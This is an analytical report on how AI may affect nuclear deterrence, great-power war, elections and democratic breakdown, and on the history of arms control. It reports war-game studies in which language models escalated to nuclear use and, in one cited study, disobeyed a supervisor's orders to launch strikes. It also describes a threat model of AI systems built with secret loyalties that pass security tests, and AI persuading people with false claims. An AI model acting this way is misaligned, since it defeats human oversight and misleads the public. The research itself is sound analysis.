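The example depends on whether AI could leave a nuclear-armed state defenceless. Such states protect their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack mainly by hiding some of their weapons on submarines and on trucks that move around. AI could combine data from satellites, underwater microphones and other sensors to find them. It might also guide missile defences against any weapons that survived a first attack, or help hackers break into the systems that carry launch orders.

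The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has predicted that a superintelligent AI could locate an enemy's nuclear weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are unsure. A nuclear bomb is simple by modern standards, and a hacker cannot reach one that has no network connection. Submarines are spread across the ocean, where churning water limits how far engine noise carries, no matter how good the listening software is. Goldstein and Salib give more weight to the possibility that AI could attack the systems that transmit launch orders.

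Fearon is more confident that nuclear deterrence will survive. In a chapter of the RAND collection, he argues that a disarming attack would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right at the same time, and that no government could rehearse the whole attack.

A calculation supports him. If an attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the attempts were independent, it would have only a 60% chance of destroying all ten. Against 100 mobile launchers, even a 99% chance for each would give a 37% chance of destroying them all, and a single survivor could destroy a city. The attempts might not be independent, because a breakthrough in detection could expose every submarine at once, or an undiscovered fault in the attacker's software could save them all.

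The defender could respond too. Decoys are cheap and multiply the number of objects an attacker must track. A state could also isolate its launch systems from outside networks. If missile defences became nearly perfect, it could deliver bombs by other means. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences could not stop. A colleague of Fearon's suggested that, if submarines became easy to find in the oceans, the great powers could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

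Fearon makes a strong case against a reliable disarming strike, but governments might take dangerous precautions against an unreliable one. Goldstein and Salib write that a president who feared assassination by drone could let more officers order a launch. A government could also build a "dead hand", a system that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the launch. Either measure would make a surprise attack less attractive but an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

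Fearon thinks few leaders would plan a nuclear first strike in peacetime just because their chances of success had improved. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side suspects the other is about to strike. Even a modest improvement in detection would matter then, because a state that expected to lose half its missiles in the next hour would feel pressure to use them.

Nuclear deterrence also protects only the interests for which a state would risk nuclear war. Goldstein and Salib expect that a country with a large lead in AI might fight more proxy wars, because its rivals could not credibly threaten nuclear retaliation over them. Taiwan is a harder case, since American and Chinese forces could fight each other directly there. Fearon suggests that better AI targeting could help China disable American forces in the region at the start of an invasion. But he expects AI to favour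 defenders overall, because attacking troops have to cross open ground or water where sensors can find them. Even a conventional war over Taiwan could end a global AI regime.

### Less time to decide

Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify a reported nuclear attack and choose a response, according to a commentary in AI Frontiers. Hypersonic glide weapons could cut that to less than ten minutes, because they manoeuvre around sensors and get closer before anyone detects them. The commentary attributes the reduction partly to AI-enabled navigation. The link to AI is weak, however, because Russia put its Avangard glide weapon into service in 2019, and a missile from a submarine near the coast could already arrive about as quickly.

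AI has a clearer effect on conventional fighting. In an opinion essay, *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) argues that only AI could react quickly enough to stop an attack by 10,000 drones or hypersonic missiles. If both sides automated their defences, a false alarm on one side might set off a real response on the other. Brundage calls the result a "flash war" and compares it to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to each other faster than people could intervene. No one could halt two armies the way a stock exchange can suspend trading after a crash.

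Governments are much less willing to automate nuclear weapons. Every nuclear-armed state except Israel and North Korea has said in some form that humans will control decisions to use them. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, none of which involved nuclear decisions. A secret programme would not have appeared in published requests, but leaders have an obvious reason to keep their most important power.

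A leader can keep that power and still depend on AI for advice. Software might assess whether a radar signal is a missile, estimate what the enemy intends or draft a list of possible responses. According to AI Frontiers, a president probably wouldn't follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. That seems right for the final choice, but a president with eight minutes to decide could not check how staff and software had produced the options.

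### Language models in nuclear war games

Several experiments have tested how language models might advise or act in such a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted each other's move and announced what they intended to do. They then secretly chose their actions at the same time, and could depart from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

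At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind intended for a battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two resulted from a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's action with a more violent one. Nuclear threats and attacks seldom worked, since the opponent reduced its level of force afterwards only 25% of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight possible concessions.

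GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not completely separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a model that shows restraint when tested in calm conditions would show the same restraint in a crisis.

The rules of the game encouraged escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a side that gained enough won outright. Civilian deaths did not affect who won. The instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. No people played the same games for comparison, and newer models have since replaced the ones Payne tested.

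Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used a different method and got a less alarming result. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. The models chose from a fixed list of responses. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but they recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

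The two results are closer than they look, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted individual answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or about 32 decisions across both sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 48% of games would include nuclear use. Payne's rules and deadlines could account for much of the remaining gap. A low rate for each decision can therefore still add up to a substantial risk if a government consults the model many times during a long crisis.

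The answers also varied between runs. All five runs produced the same answer on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea but in 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that this gap may partly reflect real differences between national strategies.

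The language of the question can also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same game with the same nine rounds of history, changing only the language. Jensen and colleagues found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to give a direct answer on whether to launch a strike. All nine answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game, so such refusals would be weak protection in a military system.

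Jensen and colleagues also tested the models on arms control, which is more directly relevant to a global regime. GLM and Gemini declined to cooperate with proposed agreements about 70% of the time, while ERNIE and GPT cooperated in more than half of their answers. In a smaller test, the models could reject the listed options, and all 14 answers that did so proposed cooperation with conditions. The high refusal rates may therefore be partly due to the models having only yes or no to choose from.

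These experiments are evidence about language models, and only indirectly about governments. The closest comparison with people is a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, which gave a US–China crisis to both models and national security experts. It found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. In another study, summarised by Fujimoto and Benz, some models disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. An arms control agreement between two states would be less reliable if both used such systems for advice about when to comply with it.

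### AI in the 2026 Iran war

The 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel shows how a great power uses AI in combat. According to AI Frontiers, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, or about one every four minutes. AI helped American and Israeli forces track their own units and possible targets, and divide the targets among thousands of strikes. Iran used AI to track tankers and American helicopters. AI Frontiers reports no link between AI and the decision to go to war, and neither side used nuclear weapons.

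The role of targeting software in the strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, is disputed. The wide use of AI in the campaign does not prove that software selected the school. An analyst could have entered outdated information, which could have caused the same strike without any AI. A software fault could have caused a correct image to be misread. An officer could also have approved the strike without enough time to check it, which would suggest that AI was producing targets faster than people could review them. Settling the dispute would require records of how the target entered the system and who approved it.

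A mistake of this kind could have wider consequences in a war between great powers. Some bases and command systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If American software mislabelled a Chinese nuclear command post as conventional and the United States struck it, China might see the strike as the start of an attempt to disarm it. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the 2026 war does not show how a nuclear power would react.

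### Forecasts of war

In a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 forecasters with strong records on other questions to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median forecaster 1%. The gap was proportionally smaller in the institute's 2022 tournament, where experts gave an 8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and forecasters gave 4%.

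The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asked 357 strategists and specialists in long-term forecasting a looser question in late 2024. About 40% expected a world war within ten years, and 48% expected someone to use a nuclear weapon. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities, so someone who thought a world war slightly more likely than not would count the same as someone who was certain of it.

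The forecasts also cover different events, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. Clare's estimate of a 35% chance of serious great-power conflict by 2100 includes wars fought without nuclear weapons. All these forecasts predate the AI advances and the Iran war of 2026, and none of the headline figures separates AI's effect from other causes of war.

The 2024 study's figures correspond to a yearly chance of about 0.24% for the experts and 0.05% for the forecasters. If such a war had an 80% chance of ending a global regime, as in the earlier example, the experts' figure would give the regime a 96% chance of avoiding that outcome for 20 years, or 89% if AI tripled the danger. The forecasters' figure would give 99%, or 98% with the tripling. The experts' starting risk is about five times the forecasters', a bigger difference than the assumed effect of AI. Smaller great-power wars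 would add to the risk under either estimate.

Not knowing whether AI makes war more or less likely is still a reason for concern. If AI were equally likely to triple the yearly chance of war or to cut it to a third, the average chance would be about 1.7 times the original, because tripling the chance adds more risk than cutting it to a third removes.

### How AI could lower the risk

AI could help officers recognise false alarms. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. Software that compared data from many sensors might reach the same judgement more reliably, but it would need to be extremely accurate because real attacks are so rare.

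Suppose that only one alarm in 1,000 was real, and that the software classified 99% of real attacks and 1% of false alarms as real. An alarm it classified as real would have only a 9% chance of being real. If it misclassified only 0.1% of false alarms, that chance would rise to about 50%, still far too low to justify a launch. Such software would be most useful for giving leaders a reason to wait.

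AI could also reduce private information by searching satellite images for undeclared bases or troop movements. States could then monitor an agreement with fewer inspectors on the ground, which would ease the trade-off between transparency and security. But software that can count a rival's mobile missile launchers can probably also help target them.

Kreps proposes that rivals use AI to simulate crises under shared rules. Before imposing a blockade, a government could simulate how its opponent would probably interpret it. Governments and companies would build their own systems and agree only on how to test and compare them. Kreps acknowledges that leaders might trust the results too much, or that the systems might repeat the same false assumptions. Better information might also fail to calm a crisis. In Payne's one game between two copies of Claude, each side found the other highly credible,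 yet the game escalated to nuclear use by the fourth turn.

Some new uncertainty might discourage war. Fearon points out that a general who suspects hidden enemy software in the army's own systems cannot be sure that a complicated attack will work. If both sides worried about this, each would have a reason not to attack first. The effect would disappear if one side's AI could find and remove every intrusion while the other's could not.

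In negotiations, AI could search thousands of possible settlements for one that both governments preferred to war. Leaders would have to trust the software first, and that trust may take longer to develop than the military uses of AI. Finding a settlement also would not solve the commitment problem. In the example of states A and B, software could propose the split of 70 to 30, but B could still abandon it after becoming stronger. A would need some way to limit B's growing advantage or to punish a breach, and a working AI regime might provide one.

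## Whether AI makes democratic breakdown more likely

The survival formula used a yearly chance of 1.5% for political breakdown, three times the figure for a great-power war, but both numbers were only illustrations. AI might affect coups and gradual democratic erosion to different degrees, and researchers measure the two in different ways.

### How researchers measure coups and erosion

Coups are events, so researchers can count them. A widely used list by the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne covers attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove a ruler illegally. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The list excludes attempts by sitting rulers to seize extra power, as South Korea's president Yoon Suk Yeol did in December 2024 when he declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly.

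Democratic erosion is gradual and often lawful at each step, so someone has to judge how far it has gone. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, asks specialists on each country to score several hundred features of its politics, such as media censorship and the impartiality of officials. Typically, five or more specialists score each feature, and V-Dem combines the results into indices from 0 to 1. Its Liberal Democracy Index covers limits on rulers as well as elections.

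On that index, the United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, by far its largest one-year drop in data going back to 1789. V-Dem's uncertainty range for 2025 is 0.51 to 0.62, so even the high estimate is well below the 2024 score. Of 25,464 yearly observations across all countries, only 36 show a larger drop. The largest was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year Germany invaded. The U.S. drop mainly reflected weaker checks on the executive and less freedom of expression. The right to vote and the freedom to form associations changed little or not at all. But V-Dem reassesses elections only in years when a country holds them, so the 2025 score still relies on its assessment of the 2024 election.

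V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years. It also lists Britain and Italy among ten countries that have newly started moving towards autocracy, according to Democracy Without Borders. Democracy improved significantly in 2025 in South Korea, a major producer of memory chips. China and Russia are already autocracies, so these indices are little help in judging the danger of a coup or a succession struggle there.

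Bright Line Watch, a group of American political scientists, surveys several hundred colleagues a few times a year. In its *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), 568 of them rated American democracy at 60 out of 100 in July, up from a low of 53 in April 2025. They had recently rated Britain at 83 and Canada at 88. 55% described the American system as having free and fair elections with only moderate checks on power, and 41% described it as having unfair elections with weak checks. The group's October survey described the same partial recovery.

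The measures all show that American democracy declined in 2025, but they differ widely on how much. The table combines these scores with those that Pew Research Center collected from Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), which also rely heavily on expert judgement. The Bright Line Watch scores come from November 2024 and the turn of 2025–26.

| Measure | Before | After | Fall |
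|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, liberal democracy (0–1) | 0.75 | 0.57 | 24% |
| V-Dem, electoral democracy (0–1) | 0.84 | 0.74 | 12% |
| Bright Line Watch (0–100) | 67 | 58 | 13% |
| Freedom House (0–100) | 84 | 81 | 4% |
| EIU (0–10) | 7.85 | 7.65 | 3% |

Critics suspect that experts' ratings reflect their own politics or the mood of the news. The conservative site Liberty Nation accuses Bright Line Watch's experts of bias and notes that their rating fell from 60 to 56 after the United States captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The complaint is fair as a criticism of the rating's stability, but a military operation without a vote in Congress does bear on the limits of presidential power. Bright Line Watch adjusts some of its experts' forecasts for their "record of excess pessimism".

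The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng criticised the expert scores more carefully. They examined facts that need little judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign of the worldwide decline that the scores showed. V-Dem researchers replied that they found little evidence that their experts had grown more pessimistic. The US president's party lost heavily in the midterm elections of November 2026, which is reassuring by Little and Meng's kind of test. Democratic erosion in the United States has so far weakened the limits on rulers much more than it has weakened competition for office.

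### Persuasion in experiments

AI is now more persuasive than skilled people in written conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. Some of the human persuaders were elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had paid time to research them. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points further than they did. In a separate test with real money, AI raised far more for charity than professional fundraisers did.

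AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had received another eight hours of coaching. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and participants could rarely tell when their partner had made something up.

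When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's influence had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. A campaign would therefore benefit most from conversations held shortly before an election.

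AI persuasion would also need voters to take part. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to have such a conversation.

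A one-point shift could still matter. If half of all voters used a chatbot that its maker had slanted in this way, overall opinion would shift by about half a point, which could decide a close election. But the experiment tested views on only one economic policy, and voters may hold firmer views about candidates.

### False content and AI's effect on elections

Researchers have tested AI on voters during real campaigns. Before the 2024 presidential election, talking with an AI for about six minutes moved Americans' support for a candidate by nearly four points out of 100, according to PsyPost. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people in which frontier models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. The participants in these studies had agreed to take part, which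 most voters would never do.

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the advertisements (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). More than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose that they used AI (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). Yet Republicans did badly. The Democrat James Talarico won the Senate race in Texas despite being one of the candidates most often shown in deepfakes (Javaid, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, 2026).

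*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds that polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas effective Republican advertising should have produced an error in the other direction. This is weak evidence, since polls go wrong for many reasons and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. The results of one campaign's AI text messages are more informative. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, so even if all of those who replied had shifted by the full 21 points that Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla measured, support among the targeted voters would have risen by less than 0.4 points.

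AI can spread falsehoods as well as opinions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, told models to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The models could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to try. Such safeguards help only if the people running the model keep them.

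Foreign governments have had more success getting false stories published than persuading readers with them. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 false news stories, some of which legitimate outlets published. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the operation. No one has measured its effect on opinion.

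False content might do more damage by making people distrust elections than by changing their votes. That distrust is already growing among Republicans, and Bright Line Watch links the growth to President Trump's repeated, unsupported claims of fraud. The share of Republicans who said American elections were free of pervasive fraud fell from 50% in February 2025 to 25% in July 2026. Among the experts Bright Line Watch surveyed, 81% said elections were free of such fraud.

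### Replacing people who could refuse

Rulers who want to break the law need soldiers to occupy buildings, police to arrest opponents and officials to keep the state running. After President Yoon declared martial law in South Korea in 2024, legislators reached the National Assembly and voted within hours to end it. The Constitutional Court, which later removed Yoon from office, attributed this to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their orders reluctantly.

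Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle even in established democracies. They describe three dangers:

- A head of state or military commander could replace staff with AI systems loyal to one person.
- The leader of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that the army or government later adopted. A military robot might pass every security test and still obey its maker in a crisis.
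- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that surpassed the best human experts in strategy, weapons development and hacking.

Replacing people with AI could make a plot more likely to succeed because fewer people would have to obey. If a plot needed ten commanders, and each had an independent 80% chance of obeying, all ten would obey only 11% of the time. If AI took over the work of seven, the chance that the other three all obeyed would be 51%. Real commanders watch each other, so their choices are not independent. One open refusal can encourage others, which makes each remaining person more important than in this calculation.

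This mechanism is a forecast, since no coup so far has depended on AI and no army could yet occupy a capital without human soldiers. Slow democratic erosion requires less advanced technology. In Wiblin's *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025), Davidson lists elected leaders using AI to dismantle checks and balances as one route to seizing power. Such a leader needs people to search records, draft indictments and identify protesters. Language models can already do much of this office work, so an official who resigned over it might be easier to replace than a general.

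AI systems could also be harder to corrupt than people if developers trained them to refuse illegal orders. GPT-5.2's refusal to promote conspiracies suggests that developers can build in some limits like this. But whoever controls a system could retrain it, so the protection would depend on several independent bodies being able to inspect the system.

### Wealth and power in few hands

Persuasive AI could increase the influence of two groups, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. The first is whoever can afford the best systems, such as large companies, well-funded campaigns and governments. The second is the companies that build the systems, because they can decide which positions their models will produce arguments for, even if every campaign has equal access. Both effects are predictions, and the midterms showed that expensive technology doesn't always win votes.

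There is better evidence that economic inequality endangers democracy. In a 2025 study, political scientists Eli Rau and Susan Stokes found that income inequality was one of the strongest predictors of where democracy had eroded this century, including in rich countries. If AI moved a large share of income from workers to the owners of a few companies, this finding would suggest a higher risk, but that shift is still a forecast. A government that drew most of its revenue from those companies might also be less responsive to ordinary taxpayers, as some oil-rich governments are.

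Political power in the United States is becoming more concentrated for reasons other than AI. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down legal protections for the heads of independent agencies, so the head of an American AI regulator would lack them too. At least three-quarters of Bright Line Watch's experts consider the loss of these protections a threat to democracy. In July 2026, Trump dismissed the three remaining members of the federal agency that certifies voting systems, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns for political reform.

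### Job losses and unrest

Automation has already affected elections. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen estimated in 2018 that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in 2016, and with them the presidency, if the use of industrial robots had not grown in the preceding years. But the study does not show that automation makes democratic breakdown more likely, because voters who replace a government over jobs are using democracy.

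Mass unemployment caused by AI might make democratic breakdown more likely. In the early 1930s about a quarter of American workers were unemployed, and the share in Germany was higher still. German democracy collapsed while American democracy survived, so the effect of unemployment evidently depends on the strength of a country's institutions and on what its politicians do. AI has not yet caused mass unemployment in any rich democracy, so the link from AI to unrest, and from unrest to breakdown, is the least tested of the mechanisms in this section.

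### Older causes and possible benefits

American democracy was declining before modern chatbots existed. Its Freedom House score fell from 94 in 2010 to 83 in 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release, and has since lost only two more points. Its V-Dem score dropped from 0.85 in 2015 to 0.73 in 2020, then partly recovered before falling steeply in 2025. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) attributes the 2025 fall to "executive aggrandizement", in which an elected leader expands the powers of the office at the expense of courts and legislatures. Leaders did this long before AI. UCLA School of Law's *Legal experts say rule of law has hit its lowest point* (2026) reports a survey of federal judges, lawyers and law professors that similarly found politicised law enforcement and executive overreach.

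Social media recommendation systems, an older kind of AI, may have contributed to the earlier decline, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest. But the timing makes it hard to blame chatbots or deepfakes for most of the decline that V-Dem and Freedom House have measured.

AI could also help democracies. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports experiments in which conversations with AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 9 to 14 points. The effect was about as strong when the model was not instructed to persuade and only supplied facts. In a 2024 study by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, an AI system drafted statements that groups of British participants might agree on. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that small charities and local campaigners could also use AI to compete with richer rivals.

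*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Chatbots' answers to practical questions about voting were about 92% to 95% accurate, but less accurate in Spanish. AI could also help legislators and journalists search government records for abuses. That would do little good if the government withheld the records or ignored their findings, and weak checks on the executive are the main American problem in V-Dem's data.

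### How often rich democracies break down

Rich democracies have rarely collapsed. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that from 1951 to 1990, 32 democracies spent a total of 736 years with an income per person above Argentina's in 1975 (about $18,000 in today's money), and none of them broke down. If the true chance of breakdown had been more than about 0.4% a year, the probability of seeing none in that time would have been less than 5%.

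The age of a democracy has been a less reliable protection. Chile and Uruguay had held elections for decades before the coups of 1973. Venezuela had been a democracy for 40 years when Hugo Chávez took office in 1999 and began to weaken the checks on the presidency. By 2020 V-Dem no longer classed Hungary as a democracy, although it was richer than Przeworski and Limongi's threshold and belonged to the European Union. But Hungary's democracy was only about 30 years old, and no country has lost a democracy both as rich and as old as the United States'.

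That record may understate the present danger in the United States, where democracy is already eroding. In July 2026, Bright Line Watch's experts gave an average chance of 8% that by 2032 Americans would be unable to vote out their rulers and those rulers would face no real checks. That is about 1.4% a year over six years, close to the 1.5% in the survival formula. The experts gave another 27% to unfair elections with weak checks, but this can't be converted into a yearly rate because 41% of the experts thought the country was already in that condition.

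If the yearly chance of breakdown were 0.4% instead of 1.5%, with the other starting values unchanged, the regime's chance of lasting 20 years would rise from 84% to about 90%. No study has estimated how much AI changes the rate of breakdown. If AI tripled the yearly chance from 0.4% to 1.2%, the regime's chance of lasting 20 years would be about 86%.

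## How arms control has fared in wars and crises between states

The worked example of the survival formula assumed that a great-power war would have an 80% chance of ending a global AI regime. There is no direct evidence for that number because no such regime exists, but governments have kept and broken arms control agreements through more than a century of wars and crises. Agreements have often failed only in part. A government can shut out inspectors and still stay within the agreed limits, or break a treaty that formally remains in force.

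### Poison gas in two world wars

At The Hague in 1899, most of the powers that later fought the First World War promised not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it into the French trenches. German officials argued that a cylinder was not a projectile. Britain released gas that September, and both sides soon fired gas in shells, which the promise plainly covered. By the end of the war, gas had killed about 90,000 people. Each side hoped gas would break the deadlock, and there were no inspectors or agreed penalties to discourage them.

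The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but it let states keep stocks of them and had no inspectors. Britain, France and the Soviet Union reserved the right to retaliate, so for them it amounted to a promise not to use gas first. In 1939 Britain, France and Germany assured one another that they would observe the protocol, and they largely did on the battlefields of Europe, although Germany broke many other laws of war.

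Fear of retaliation is the best-supported explanation. Both sides had large stocks of gas, and Churchill warned in 1942 that Britain would use it against Germany if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. Only Germany had nerve agents, but Hitler's advisers wrongly suspected that the Allies had them too. In July 1944 Churchill asked his planners whether Britain should use gas, and they advised against it, partly because Germany could retaliate with gas. Gas was also of limited use to fast-moving armies whose opponents had masks. Moral objections cannot explain German restraint, since the German government used poison gas to murder Jews and others in extermination camps. The protocol's legal force cannot explain American restraint either, because the United States did not ratify it until 1975.

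The Geneva Protocol failed where the victims could not retaliate. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, although both countries were parties. Japan, which had signed the protocol but not ratified it, used gas in China.

### From the Baruch Plan to the hotline

The Baruch Plan of 1946 failed before any agreement was reached. The Soviet Union would not accept strict monitoring and sanctions, as Trager (2022) notes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*. The order of the steps was also a problem, because the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its bomb project while the United States still had bombs, and then trust the Americans to give them up. Fearon later described this kind of commitment problem.

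The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests in 1958 without signing a treaty. This informal arrangement failed when the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a confrontation over Berlin. The United States followed two weeks later.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 instead led to two agreements. During the crisis, one long message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington and be decoded. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter line, the hotline. They first used it in a crisis during the 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, to explain the movements of their fleets.

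In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union offered at most three. Each side could detect the banned tests from far away, so the treaty needed no inspectors. None of the three has tested above ground since, but they could move their tests underground, which limited what they gave up. France and China did not sign and went on testing in the atmosphere.

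### Agreements made during the Vietnam War

The hotline and the test ban both outlasted the Vietnam War, in which the Soviet Union armed North Vietnam against American forces. During that war, Washington and Moscow also led negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968. Both wanted to stop other countries, including West Germany, from getting nuclear weapons, and the treaty let them keep their own.

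The invasion of Czechoslovakia by Soviet and allied troops in August 1968 delayed arms control more than the Vietnam War did. President Lyndon Johnson was about to announce talks on limiting missiles, but he cancelled the announcement after the invasion. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began 15 months later under a new president.

The talks produced their first agreements, known as SALT I, at a summit in Moscow in May 1972. Less than three weeks earlier, Richard Nixon had ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, and American bombing had already damaged Soviet merchant ships there. The Soviet leadership held the summit anyway. One agreement restricted defences against missiles and the other froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Each side checked the other's compliance by satellite, without having to admit inspectors, and promised not to interfere with the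 other's satellites.

These agreements show that governments can limit their most important weapons while one of them is fighting the other's ally. They are weaker evidence about a war between the parties themselves, because neither power's survival was at stake in Vietnam.

### SALT II after the invasion of Afghanistan

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It set equal ceilings on missile launchers and heavy bombers. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote, and the treaty never came into force.

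Both governments nevertheless said they would do nothing to undercut SALT II. Ronald Reagan had called the treaty "fatally flawed" as a candidate but kept to its main limits as president. In 1985 he had the navy dismantle an older missile submarine to stay within them, even though his administration was accusing the Soviet Union of violations, such as encrypting data from missile tests. The United States exceeded one of the limits in November 1986, nearly a year after the treaty would have expired.

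The crisis stopped ratification, but both governments still complied for about seven years. Complying was fairly easy because it mostly meant retiring old weapons as new ones arrived. Each government also expected the other to build faster if there were no limits, and each could count the other's launchers from space.

### The end of the INF Treaty and New START

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further by allowing on-site inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty by 1991. In 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea, the United States accused Russia of testing a missile the treaty banned, which Russia denied. The treaty's inspections had ended on schedule in 2001, so inspectors could not help settle the dispute. The United States withdrew in 2019, and its officials also objected that the treaty left China free to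 build such missiles. The parties were not at war with each other, and the alleged cheating and China's growing arsenal contributed more to the treaty's end than any sudden crisis did.

New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The two sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to resume them, and in February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. He complained that Western governments wanted to inspect bomber bases they had helped Ukraine attack. Russia stopped sharing data about its forces but said it would stay within the limits and keep giving notice of missile launches. The US State Department later reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024.

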